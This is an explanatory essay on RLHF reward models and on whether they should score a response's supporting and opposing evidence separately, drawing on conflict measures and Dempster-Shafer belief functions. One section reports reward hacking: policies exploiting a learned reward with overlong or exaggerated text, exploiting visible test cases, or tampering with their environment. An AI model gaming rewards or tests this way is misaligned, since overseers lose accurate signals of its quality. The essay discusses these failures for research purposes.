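# Should reward models represent evidence for and against a response separately?

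## How a reward model scores a response, and what one number can hide

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. Developers rely on it where no program can check whether a response is right, such as in explaining something clearly, striking a suitable tone or giving careful medical advice. It uses a reward model, a second neural network that predicts, as a single number, how good people would find a response. Some researchers have proposed keeping two numbers in judgments of this kind, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. Whether reward models should do the same depends on what the single number leaves out and whether anyone can recover it.

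Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect comparisons from human raters and train the reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

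Training recipes have grown longer since then, and developers now often have a program check answers in mathematics and code and supply the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard these rewards as complementing RLHF rather than replacing it, because a checker captures only a narrow notion of quality.

### From comparisons to a score

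A reward model is trained on examples that each contain a prompt, two responses and a rater's choice between them. Liu and colleagues take one example from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

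To turn many such choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea.

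The reward model itself is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that produces a single number for the whole response. Training minimises this loss on each comparison:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces the loss, so each step pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's.

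The formula doesn't fix where zero lies. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. The absolute reward value therefore "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it.

Some reward models write critiques in prose. Wu (2025) covers these in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, but finds that single numbers are the most common format because they are simple and fit reinforcement learning directly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, is based on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it also assumes that one number per response is enough.

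### Training against the score

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. The usual objective is

average of r(response) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, the one that entered this stage. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. In the exact solution to this objective, the policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier depends on the response only through its score, so with β at 0.1, any response with a score of 0.2 gets a multiplier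 of about 7.4 before rescaling.

The drift penalty is there because the score only approximates how good a response is. Reward hacking occurs when the policy finds responses that the reward model scores higher than their quality warrants. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated text as familiar symptoms. They also explain that a reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still fail in this way, because its accuracy is an average over the responses that raters saw, whereas training moves the policy towards whichever responses score highest, including kinds that were rare or absent in the data. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model's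 score no longer carried over to the other's.

The term now also covers exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the environment in which a program runs (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the problem relevant to a learned reward, which is optimisation against a compressed proxy for the real objective. A second number would reduce this compression, but it would not necessarily restore the information whose absence policies exploit.

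### Two answers with the same score

A medical answer might give sound, well-organised advice about a common condition but omit a dangerous interaction with a drug the patient is taking. Another might reply vaguely to an obscure question, with a sensible remark or two and nothing identifiably wrong. We can describe the strength of the evidence for and against each response with two non-negative numbers, support and opposition. The first answer might have support of 0.9 and opposition of 0.7, and the second support of 0.2 and opposition of 0.

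Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, apply the same approach to ordinary prediction models. They split a model's prediction about a single case into contributions that raise it and contributions that lower it, then add up each side to get support and opposition. The net score is support minus opposition, and the total evidence is their sum. Both medical answers have a net score of 0.2, but one has total evidence of 1.6 and the other 0.2.

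(The figures presuppose a scale on which zero marks an even balance. As the Bradley-Terry formula shows, a reward model fitted to comparisons does not come with one.)

With two numbers there are four broad states, and a developer has reason to act differently in each.

| State | Example | Support | Opposition | Net score | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | The same sound advice, with the drug warning included | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Reward it |
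| Clearly bad | A wrong dose and little else | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | Penalise it |
| Conflict | Sound advice without the drug warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Have a pharmacist repair the flaw, then train on the repaired answer as better than the original |
| Ignorance | A vague reply to an obscure question | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Pay for an expert's opinion, or look up sources, before rewarding anything |

The net score separates the clearly good answer from the clearly bad one, but it doesn't distinguish the other two, which need very different next steps. A pharmacist's review would help with the drug-interaction answer because it has a specific omission to fix. More raters of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would find the same merits and the same omission.

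The boundaries between the states are a matter of choice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) sets them with two thresholds. The total evidence must reach a minimum, and then the net score must be a large enough share of that total. If both thresholds are 0.5, the vague answer fails the first because its total evidence is only 0.2. The drug-interaction answer passes the first with a total of 1.6 but fails the second, because its net score of 0.2 is only an eighth of that total.

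A single score is enough for choosing between answers if the reward model gives flaws the right weight. In the example, an answer that omits a dangerous interaction gets 0.2 because the flaw counts for too little, and raising the opposition from 0.7 to 3 would fix that. We should therefore be suspicious when a second number merely makes up for a badly fitted first one. But the corrected score would still not distinguish a good answer with one fatal, fixable flaw from an answer that is bad throughout. The weighing can also go wrong during training. A policy could add a friendlier opening and a neat summary to the drug-interaction answer, raising its support to 1.2 and its net score to 0.5, without fixing the omission.

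### Evidence about a response and evidence about a pair

In the model behind Flanigan and Si's thresholds, the two scores describe a person's reasons for preferring option A to option B and their reasons for preferring B to A, rather than one option's merits and flaws. Each of the person's priorities favours one option with some strength, and the model adds up the two sides separately, weighting each priority by its importance. The person is in conflict when both sides are strong, as in a choice between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers, and indifferent when both are weak, as in a choice of whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Flanigan and Si show that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which only the difference between the two sides affects the answer, so conflict and indifference have no separate effect on what people choose.

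Proposals for richer reward models often confuse evidence about whether a single response is good with evidence about which of two responses is better. If two nearly identical answers are both complete and correct, each is clearly good, but there is no reason to prefer either one. If two answers both omit the drug interaction and one is better written, the preference is clear, but the evidence about each answer still conflicts. A reader who values both brevity and completeness may be torn between a brief correct answer and a thorough correct one, although neither has a serious flaw. When the evidence on both sides of a comparison is weak, it can mean that the judge understands both answers fully and has no preference, rather than that the judge lacks information.

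Part of the confusion arises because developers train reward models on pairs of responses but then use them to score one response at a time. Wu calls this pointwise scoring and finds that it is the most widely used pattern. A method can learn to detect when two responses are hard to choose between without learning to find strong merits and serious flaws in either one.

The label from a forced comparison also hides information, because it records which response is better, with no option for a tie, a conflict or "don't know". An influential early experiment, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), gave raters more options. They watched pairs of short clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and could choose one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good"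 as half a vote for each clip and left the incomparable pairs out of the database. The training data therefore didn't record whether a rater who couldn't compare two clips was torn between them or couldn't make sense of either.

Since then, developers have collected preferences on different scales, but almost all reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, contrasts a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle and the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which had no midpoint and so forced raters to choose a direction. For Llama 2, Meta kept the strength of each preference as a margin by which the chosen response had to win, but it dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. This is some reason not to assume that richer labels will help, although a margin measures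 only the size of a difference, not the considerations on each side.

### Error bars and separate qualities

One established practice is to attach an error bar to the score, for instance by training several reward models and measuring how far they disagree. This may show where evidence is lacking but entirely miss conflicts in the evidence, because an error bar estimates how much the score would change if the data were different. Suppose fifty pharmacists review the drug-interaction answer, and all of them praise the same advice and note the same omission. The score of 0.2 is now very precise, even though the evidence conflicts as strongly as before. The vague answer, however, should have a wide error bar if the method works. A developer who lowers rewards wherever the reward model is uncertain (a policy known as pessimism) would therefore mark down the vague answer and leave the dangerous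 one alone.

Separate numbers for support and opposition can also be ambiguous. Suppose experts have examined an answer closely and found it merely bland. If the two numbers measure how much there is to praise and to criticise, both are low, and the answer looks just like one that nobody could assess. If they count the evidence collected, both may be high, and the evidence appears to conflict. Any proposal to use two numbers therefore has to specify what they measure. Some formal theories, such as belief functions, represent the uncommitted part of a judgment with a separate quantity.

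The other established practice is to score several qualities separately. Lambert lists what a reward model combines into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. Scoring these separately can also produce totals for support and opposition. If the drug-interaction answer gets +0.9 for helpfulness and −0.7 for safety, adding the positive and negative scores separately gives the pair in the example. But a response can also have strengths and flaws within one quality. An answer with four accurate claims and one dangerous error might get a middling score for accuracy, which hides the conflict just as the overall score did. Separate verdicts are also often merged in the end. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes how judges that grade against a rubric, or list of criteria, can serve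 as reward models by combining their verdicts on each criterion into a single preference score.

Whether a reward model should output support and opposition separately depends on three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. The first is whether a single score loses information that would change what a developer or a training algorithm ought to do. The medical example, which uses figures chosen to make the point, shows that it can. The second is whether a model can learn the two numbers from data that developers can actually get. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, forced comparisons constrain only differences between net scores, so every split into support and opposition with the same net score fits them equally well. The third is whether the trained policy improves. Standard reinforcement learning needs one reward per response, so somebody has to combine the two numbers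 again, and subtracting opposition from support will train the same policy as before.

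## The mathematics of what a net score leaves out

Many pairs of numbers have the same difference, which is why the drug-interaction answer and the vague one both scored 0.2. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *The Weight of Arguments* (1921, reissued 2012), saw the same problem with evidence in general. He argued that a probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence can leave that balance, and therefore the probability, unchanged while still giving the conclusion "a more substantial basis". Keynes called this second quantity the weight of an argument, and admitted he wasn't sure how much it mattered.

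Opoku and Banahene prove two theorems that bear on his doubt. The first gives the conditions under which a confidence score hides how far the evidence conflicts, and the second gives the conditions under which knowing the conflict would help predict a model's mistakes. The two are easy to confuse, but an argument for richer reward models is incomplete if it rests only on the first.

### Measuring conflict

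The method needs a trained classifier that gives each case a score, positive for yes and negative for no, and an attribution method, which is a rule for dividing that score among the inputs. In one of their artificial data sets the score is

2.2·x1 − 2.0·x2 + 0.25·x3

Suppose each input averages zero. In a case with x1 = 2, x2 = 1.2 and x3 = 0, the first input adds 4.4 and the second subtracts 2.4, so the net score is 2.0. In a case with x1 = 1, x2 = 0.1 and x3 = 0, the first adds 2.2 and the second subtracts 0.2, so the net score is again 2.0. The classifier's confidence is 88% in both cases.

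Let S+ stand for support (4.4 in the first case), S− for opposition (2.4), N for the net score (2.0) and M for total evidence (6.8). Opoku and Banahene define conflict as

C = 2·min(S+, S−) / M

Conflict is 0 when all the evidence is on one side and 1 when the sides balance. Conflict is 0.71 in the first example and 0.17 in the second.

A short proof ties conflict to the net score. The larger side minus the smaller is |N|, and the larger plus the smaller is M. Subtracting the first from the second gives M − |N| = 2·min(S+, S−), and dividing by M gives

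C = 1 − |N|/M

For the drug-interaction answer, with support of 0.9 and opposition of 0.7, conflict is 1 − 0.2/1.6 = 0.875. For the vague answer, it is 1 − 0.2/0.2 = 0. A net score of 0.2 can come from any total of 0.2 or more, so conflict can be anywhere from 0 to just under 1.

Conflict does not measure ignorance. An answer with support of 0.9 and no opposition has a conflict of 0, just like the vague one. If the net score is zero, conflict is 1 whether support and opposition are both 0.01 or both 5. A developer therefore needs both the net score and the total to tell all four states apart.

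Opoku and Banahene also argue that conflict makes a decision fragile. They define a flip margin, the amount of evidence that would have to move from the winning side to the losing side to bring the net score to zero. It equals |N|/2, or M(1 − C)/2. If total evidence is held constant, more conflict means a smaller margin. But the two medical answers have the same net score, so both have a margin of 0.1. The drug-interaction answer is more fragile only if errors grow with the amount of evidence. For example, lowering support by 15% and raising opposition by 15% reduces its net score to −0.04 but leaves the vague answer at 0.17.

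### What confidence reveals about conflict

A logistic classifier, the kind used in most of their experiments, has a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−|N|)) in the answer it picks, which is the same sigmoid curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each confidence level corresponds to exactly one value of |N|, so the confidence determines the size of the net score.

The first theorem follows from the identity. Once |N| is known, C = 1 − |N|/M can vary only if M varies, and M = |N|/(1 − C) can vary only if C does. Confidence therefore determines conflict if and only if it also determines total evidence. The theorem also says how much conflict varies among cases with the same confidence:

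variance of C = N² × variance of 1/M

If half the answers that score 0.2 resembled the drug-interaction answer and the other half resembled the vague one, 1/M would be 0.625 for the first half and 5 for the second. Conflict, which ranges from 0 to 1, would then have a variance of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

The theorem requires the contributions to add up exactly to the distance between the score and the decision threshold. This is awkward for a Bradley-Terry reward model, which, unlike a classifier, has no fixed zero to use as a threshold. If we add 5 points to every score and count them as support, the drug-interaction answer's support rises to 5.9, its opposition stays at 0.7, and its conflict drops from 0.875 to 0.21.

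Comparing two responses avoids the difficulty because the constant cancels in r(A) − r(B). Opoku and Banahene's extension to more than two classes uses similar gaps between the predicted class and each rival. Applied to responses, though, it would measure conflict in the evidence for preferring A to B, rather than whether A has both merits and flaws.

### When knowing the conflict helps

Suppose an auditor uses a classifier's confidence in each prediction to estimate how likely that prediction is to be wrong. The second theorem gives the most that the auditor could reduce the squared error of these estimates by also learning the conflict. This maximum is the variance of the error rate across levels of conflict among cases with the same confidence, averaged over all cases.

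Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20% of the cases at some confidence level. If it is wrong on 30% of the high-conflict half and 10% of the low-conflict half, knowing the conflict lowers the auditor's average squared error from 0.16 to 0.15. If it is wrong on 20% of each half, the auditor's error stays at 0.16, however widely the conflict varies.

*Weight of Evidence*, by the statistician I. J. Good, contains an example of the second situation, in which the task is to tell a fair die from a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and every other roll multiplies them by 4/5. Good takes logarithms of these factors so that the weights of evidence add up like weights in the two pans of a scale. In decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm), a six is worth about +3 and any other roll about −1.

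If the odds that a die is loaded start out even, a single roll of six makes them 2 to 1, and thirty-eight rolls with ten sixes make them 1.98 to 1. The total evidence is 3 decibans in the first case and 57 in the second. As the first theorem allows, conflict also differs greatly, at 0 and 0.95, even though confidence is almost the same. Someone who bets that the die is loaded will be wrong about a third of the time in both cases, so the conflict doesn't help predict errors here.

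So conflict can help only where the score is not the best estimate that the inputs allow. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) studied this gap in classifiers generally. For example, a cancer test that assigns a group of patients a 60% risk can be right on average even if half of them certainly have cancer and the other half have a 20% risk. They analysed the resulting loss with the same kind of variance identity, and found such hidden differences in pre-trained vision and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data. An extra variable could therefore help in large networks, but the identity doesn't show that this variable should be conflict, and a better-fitted score might remove the need for one.

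Opoku and Banahene checked both theorems in a simulation with 50 repetitions of 6,000 cases. They measured the benefit of conflict as a gain in AUC (area under the curve). For error prediction, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means that right predictions tend to get higher risk estimates than wrong ones.

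When confidence determined the total evidence, adding conflict changed the AUC by −0.000002 on average. When total evidence varied within each confidence level, adding conflict raised the AUC by 0.0221 on average. But the researchers had made errors depend on conflict in the second scenario, so the gain shows only that their procedure can detect a link where one exists. They didn't simulate a case like the die, where total evidence varies but errors don't depend on it.

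Opoku and Banahene's artificial data set with three inputs comes close to that situation. The error rate was 6.2% in the quarter of cases with the least conflict and 35.8% in the quarter with the most. They take this as a sign that conflict carries information that confidence can hide. But they drew each label at random, with a probability that depended only on the true score, so among cases with the same true score, the labels are independent of conflict. High-conflict cases have more errors because their scores tend to be near zero, which confidence already shows.

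### Tests on real data

The better tests control for confidence. The paper counts 22 data sets, though its list of sources names 21, and it uses 16 of them to test whether conflict adds anything to confidence as a predictor of errors. For each, the researchers trained a logistic classifier, selected the most confident half of its test predictions, and fitted two models to predict which of those were wrong. The first model used confidence and attribution entropy, which measures how evenly the contributions are spread over the inputs. The second also used conflict.

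Adding conflict raised the AUC on 13 of the 16 data sets, although the gain was only 0.001 on two of them. The median gain was just under 0.03. The table lists the five largest gains, followed by two data sets with no gain. Its last column gives the error rate for high-conflict cases minus the error rate for low-conflict cases, in percentage points.

| Data set | AUC without conflict | AUC with conflict | Gain | Difference in error rate |
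|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Telescope | 0.586 | 0.730 | 0.144 | +22.9 |
| Credit-card default | 0.562 | 0.653 | 0.091 | −12.9 |
| Bank marketing | 0.853 | 0.922 | 0.069 | −17.2 |
| Mammography | 0.794 | 0.859 | 0.065 | −6.3 |
| Adult income | 0.783 | 0.839 | 0.056 | −0.2 |
| Electricity | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.000 | +8.3 |
| Spambase | 0.547 | 0.518 | −0.029 | +0.3 |

The negative results matter more than the gains. In a simpler comparison on a diabetes-prediction data set, the classifier got 5.0% of the confident low-conflict cases wrong and 17.7% of the confident high-conflict ones, as one might expect. On bank marketing, conflict was also informative, but the relationship was reversed, with error rates of 17.6% for low-conflict cases and only 0.7% for high-conflict ones.

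Opoku and Banahene suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that a badly specified model can be confident and internally consistent and still be wrong. Another possible explanation is that they used balanced classifiers, which give a rare outcome extra weight in training and so tend to produce false alarms about it. The first error-predicting model was given each prediction's confidence but not the predicted outcome. If the false alarms had low conflict, conflict may have partly acted as a proxy for the predicted outcome. Under the second theorem, the value of conflict depends on what the auditor already knows, so a gain over two other measures could shrink once a third is added.

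Because the link between conflict and errors can reverse, the researchers propose a check called ScopeGate, which tests on held-out cases whether errors become more common as conflict rises. Only Magic Telescope and Electricity passed it in every repetition, and Electricity had shown no gain in AUC. Magic Telescope is therefore the only one of the 16 data sets on which conflict both clearly added information and reliably went with more errors. Sending the most conflicted 30% of confident predictions on Magic Telescope to a reviewer would cut the error rate among the rest from about 12.4% to 6.6%, but the same rule would raise the error rate on Adult Income. A developer who wanted to lower rewards for conflicted responses, as pessimism does for uncertain ones, would first need to run a similar check.

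### How the split depends on the method

The model determines the net score, but the division into support and opposition depends on the choices of the person dividing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the available methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. Many methods compare the case with a reference point. If every medical answer in the reference includes the drug warning, omitting it counts as 0.7 of opposition. If no answer in the reference includes it, the omission counts as zero, and the 0.7 becomes part of the constant that links the reference to the threshold.

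Dividing an answer into finer features can also increase conflict. Suppose the sound advice, worth 0.9, consists of one part worth +1.4 and another worth −0.5. If we list the parts separately, support becomes 1.4 and opposition 1.2, and conflict rises from 0.875 to 0.92. If we treat the whole answer as one feature, support is 0.2, and opposition and conflict are both zero. The net score is 0.2 in all three cases.

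Even when the method is fixed, two models that reach the same decisions can divide the evidence differently. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models with identical yes-or-no predictions, across 24 data sets. In 35.4% of them, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. In one example, two models rate the same defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions count most in one and age in the other. The study compared rankings rather than totals, so models that disagree about particular inputs could still have similar amounts of support and opposition. Still, a developer can't assume that two reward models with matching scores would split the evidence the same way.

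### From tables of data to reward models

Opoku and Banahene ran all their experiments on real data with tabular classifiers, whose inputs are measurements such as age or income. They leave experiments on text to future work, although their mathematical identities also hold for text when signed contributions are available.

Two projects have produced such contributions for reward models. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that people can interpret. *IR³* (2026) gives each feature a fixed weight, positive if the feature raises the reward and negative if it lowers it, and multiplies the weight by how active the feature is. The products add up to an approximation of the score. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), one positively weighted feature responds to offers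 of guidance and support, and another responds to mathematical reasoning.

Adding up the positive and negative products separately would give support and opposition for any response, without new labels or a new reward model. But the result would reflect only what the reward model already detects. If the model doesn't detect the missing drug warning, no feature represents the omission, and opposition is zero. The features also reproduce the model's activity imperfectly, so the contributions don't add up exactly as the first theorem requires. Whether a model could learn a better split from preference labels is a separate problem.

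A developer may need a second number to choose between repairing a response and asking an expert, as well as to predict errors. Walsh (2026), in *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration*, proposes keeping only the distinctions in the evidence that would change which action is best. In a small simulation, the controller that always kept the most detail committed to the right hypothesis most often. It still scored lower overall than controllers that adjusted the level of detail, because detail used up resources and divided similar cases into groups too small to learn from. A developer who sorts responses by two numbers would also have fewer examples of each kind, although Walsh's simulation contains no reward model. A training algorithm that needs only the average reward may not need the second number.

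Mathematically, a net score cannot reveal total evidence by itself, and adding the missing information can improve error prediction only if error rates vary with it. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do for reward models. A researcher could take held-out comparisons for which a reward model predicts the same chance of a preference, group them by conflict, and check whether raters disagree with the model more often in some groups than in others. Opoku and Banahene's results suggest that the answer would differ between tasks, perhaps with conflict raising disagreement in some and lowering it in others. Running the same experiment on the merits and flaws of single responses would require an independent judgment of whether each response is good, which comparisons do not provide.

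## Belief functions: leaving part of a judgment uncommitted

Opoku and Banahene's method assigns every part of a score to support or opposition, so it cannot show that the evidence leaves a question open. Belief functions, which generalise probability, can show this. Dempster (1967) laid the groundwork in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, with lower and upper probabilities and a rule for combining sources of information. Glenn Shafer extended the idea from statistics to evidence of any kind in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that he took seriously the old notion that people distribute their belief among hypotheses, but let them commit some of it to a group of hypotheses without dividing it within the group. Artificial-intelligence researchers adopted the result in the 1980s under the name Dempster-Shafer theory.

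### Good, bad or either

When an answer must be either good or bad, the theory divides a total belief of 1 into three masses, m(good), m(bad) and m(either). m(either) is the part of the belief that stays uncommitted because the evidence gives no reason to assign it to one side.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer illustrates this with a witness, Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like her are reliable 90% of the time. If Betty is reliable, the tree fell. If she isn't, it may or may not have fallen. Shafer therefore assigns a mass of 0.9 to "fell", 0.1 to "either", and 0 to "did not fall". To state a probability, he would also have to estimate how often a tree really has fallen on a car when an unreliable witness says so.

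The belief in "good" is the mass committed to it, and its plausibility is whatever the evidence against it leaves over:

Bel(good) = m(good)

Pl(good) = 1 − m(bad) = m(good) + m(either)

The two numbers form an interval whose width is the uncommitted mass.

| Evidence about an answer | m(good) | m(bad) | m(either) | Interval for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Half of all such answers are known to be good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
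| A sensible remark or two (the vague answer) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 |

Someone who had to give a single probability would probably say 0.5 in both of the first two cases. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) object to using 0.5 to express ignorance when people advise a learning agent. An adviser who reports 0.5 for a move they know nothing about tells the agent that the move is as likely to help as not, which could mislead it.

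The vague answer fits the scheme as it stands, but the drug-interaction answer does not, because its support of 0.9 and opposition of 0.7 add up to more than 1. Its support and opposition have to come from separate sources, which we then combine. The numbers now measure how far the evidence justifies a verdict of "good" or "bad", rather than how much merit the answer has or how serious its flaw is.

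### Dempster's rule on the drug-interaction answer

Suppose a physician reads the answer and calls it good, and a pharmacist calls it bad. Based on how much we trust each of them, we assign a mass of 0.9 to the physician's verdict and 0.7 to the pharmacist's, and leave the remaining 0.1 and 0.3 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities that both masses allow.

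| | Pharmacist: bad (0.7) | Pharmacist: either (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician: good (0.9)** | contradiction, 0.63 | good, 0.27 |
| **Physician: either (0.1)** | bad, 0.07 | either, 0.03 |

No answer can be both good and bad, so the rule discards the 0.63 and divides the other three products by their total, 0.37. That gives 0.73 for good, 0.19 for bad and 0.08 for either. The interval for "good" runs from 0.73 to 0.81, so a sharp disagreement between two experts now looks like fairly confident approval.

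Shafer defends the discarding step with the witness example. If Betty says something we know to be false, we drop the possibility that she was reliable. Similarly, if two verdicts contradict each other, at most one of them can be reliable. The possibility that both are reliable had a probability of 0.63 before we compared the verdicts, but the contradiction rules it out.

This argument works if the physician and the pharmacist are answering the same question and one of them is mistaken. It fails if the physician is right that the advice is sound and the pharmacist is right that a warning is missing. Pearl (1990) makes a similar distinction in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. Two decoded messages from one truthful sender cannot contradict each other, so discarding the contradictory cases is reasonable. In planning a construction project, however, a contradiction means that the planner can't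 meet all the constraints, which may well be true. Pearl concludes that Dempster's rule does not apply there.

One remedy is to ask separately whether the answer has strong merits and whether it has a serious flaw. This follows Shafer's advice to make the list of possibilities detailed enough to separate the uncertainties in different bodies of evidence. The physician's report is evidence on the first question and the pharmacist's on the second. The four products are the same as before, but the 0.63 now goes to "strong merits and a serious flaw". Since that state is possible, nothing needs to be discarded, and the belief in merits stays at 0.9 and the belief in a flaw at 0.7. However, the result no longer includes a verdict on the whole answer, so somebody has to decide how much the flaw matters.

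Dempster's rule also requires independent sources. If ten reviewers each justify a belief of 0.2 that the vague answer is good, the rule combines them into 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. That is reasonable if each reviewer had separate grounds, but if all ten relied on the same sensible remark, the belief should have stayed at 0.2. Ten reward models trained on the same comparisons would have the same problem. Critics complained that Shafer offered no formal test of independence. Shafer replies that Bayesians must make an equally intuitive judgment about whether their own rule applies, since they can't determine this mathematically.

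### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example associated with Lotfi Zadeh's 1986 paper *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence*. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of their values for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and rescales, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

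Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The first doctor gave no mass to concussion and left none uncommitted, which means treating concussion as impossible. The second did the same with meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour remains. A Bayesian who gave the three diagnoses equal prior probabilities and multiplied them by the doctors' numbers, treated as likelihoods, would reach the same conclusion.

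They also point out that the theory has a remedy, called discounting, for sources that may be wrong. If we trust each doctor only 90%, we multiply each doctor's masses by 0.9 and leave the remaining 0.1 uncommitted among all three diagnoses. With this small allowance for error, Dempster's rule no longer gives the absurd result. It now assigns about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.01 to the tumour, with 0.05 uncommitted.

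These are good replies to the charge that the rule is incoherent, but in practice someone still has to choose the discount beforehand, and the rule throws away the best reason to distrust the doctors, the contradictory mass of 0.9999. In the running example both experts already leave some mass uncommitted, so nothing as extreme happens. A developer who saw only the final values of 0.73, 0.19 and 0.08 would still have no obvious warning that the experts had disagreed.

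### Keeping the contradiction

Several alternatives treat the 0.63 differently. Philippe Smets, a Belgian physician and statistician, kept it as a fourth mass on "contradiction". Grabisch and Yasar (2024), in *Frequentist belief update under ambiguous evidence in social networks*, explain that this suits an "open world", where the truth may not be among the listed hypotheses. This fits the drug-interaction answer well, because the hypotheses "good" and "bad" leave out "good but for one omission".

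Ronald Yager proposed adding the contradictory mass to "either" instead, reasoning that we learn nothing from sources that contradict each other. Grabisch and Yasar average the masses, so that each new piece of evidence changes a belief only slightly. They object that under Dempster's rule a sufficiently certain source can completely overturn someone's view.

| Rule | Good | Bad | Either | Contradiction |
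|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 | discarded |
| Smets | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Yager | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.66 | moved to "either" |
| Averaging | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | does not arise |

Only Smets's version shows directly that the evidence conflicts. Yager's makes the drug-interaction answer look impossible to assess, so a developer would look for more opinions when the answer needs to be repaired. Averaging keeps both sides visible, but agreement doesn't increase confidence. If two independent experts each justify 0.9 for "good", averaging gives 0.9, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.99.

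People also differ in how they handle conflicting evidence. In *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley (2007) asked participants to divide their belief among suspects in a hypothetical legal case. When the evidence pointed to different suspects, most participants kept their support on the suspects it implicated. A minority withdrew support and became undecided, which is similar to how Yager's rule treats conflict.

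### Pearl's objections

Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probabilistic reasoning, argued that belief functions measure the wrong quantity. He interpreted the belief in a claim as the probability that the evidence *proves* it. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty. Replacing parts based on the second probability could be wasteful.

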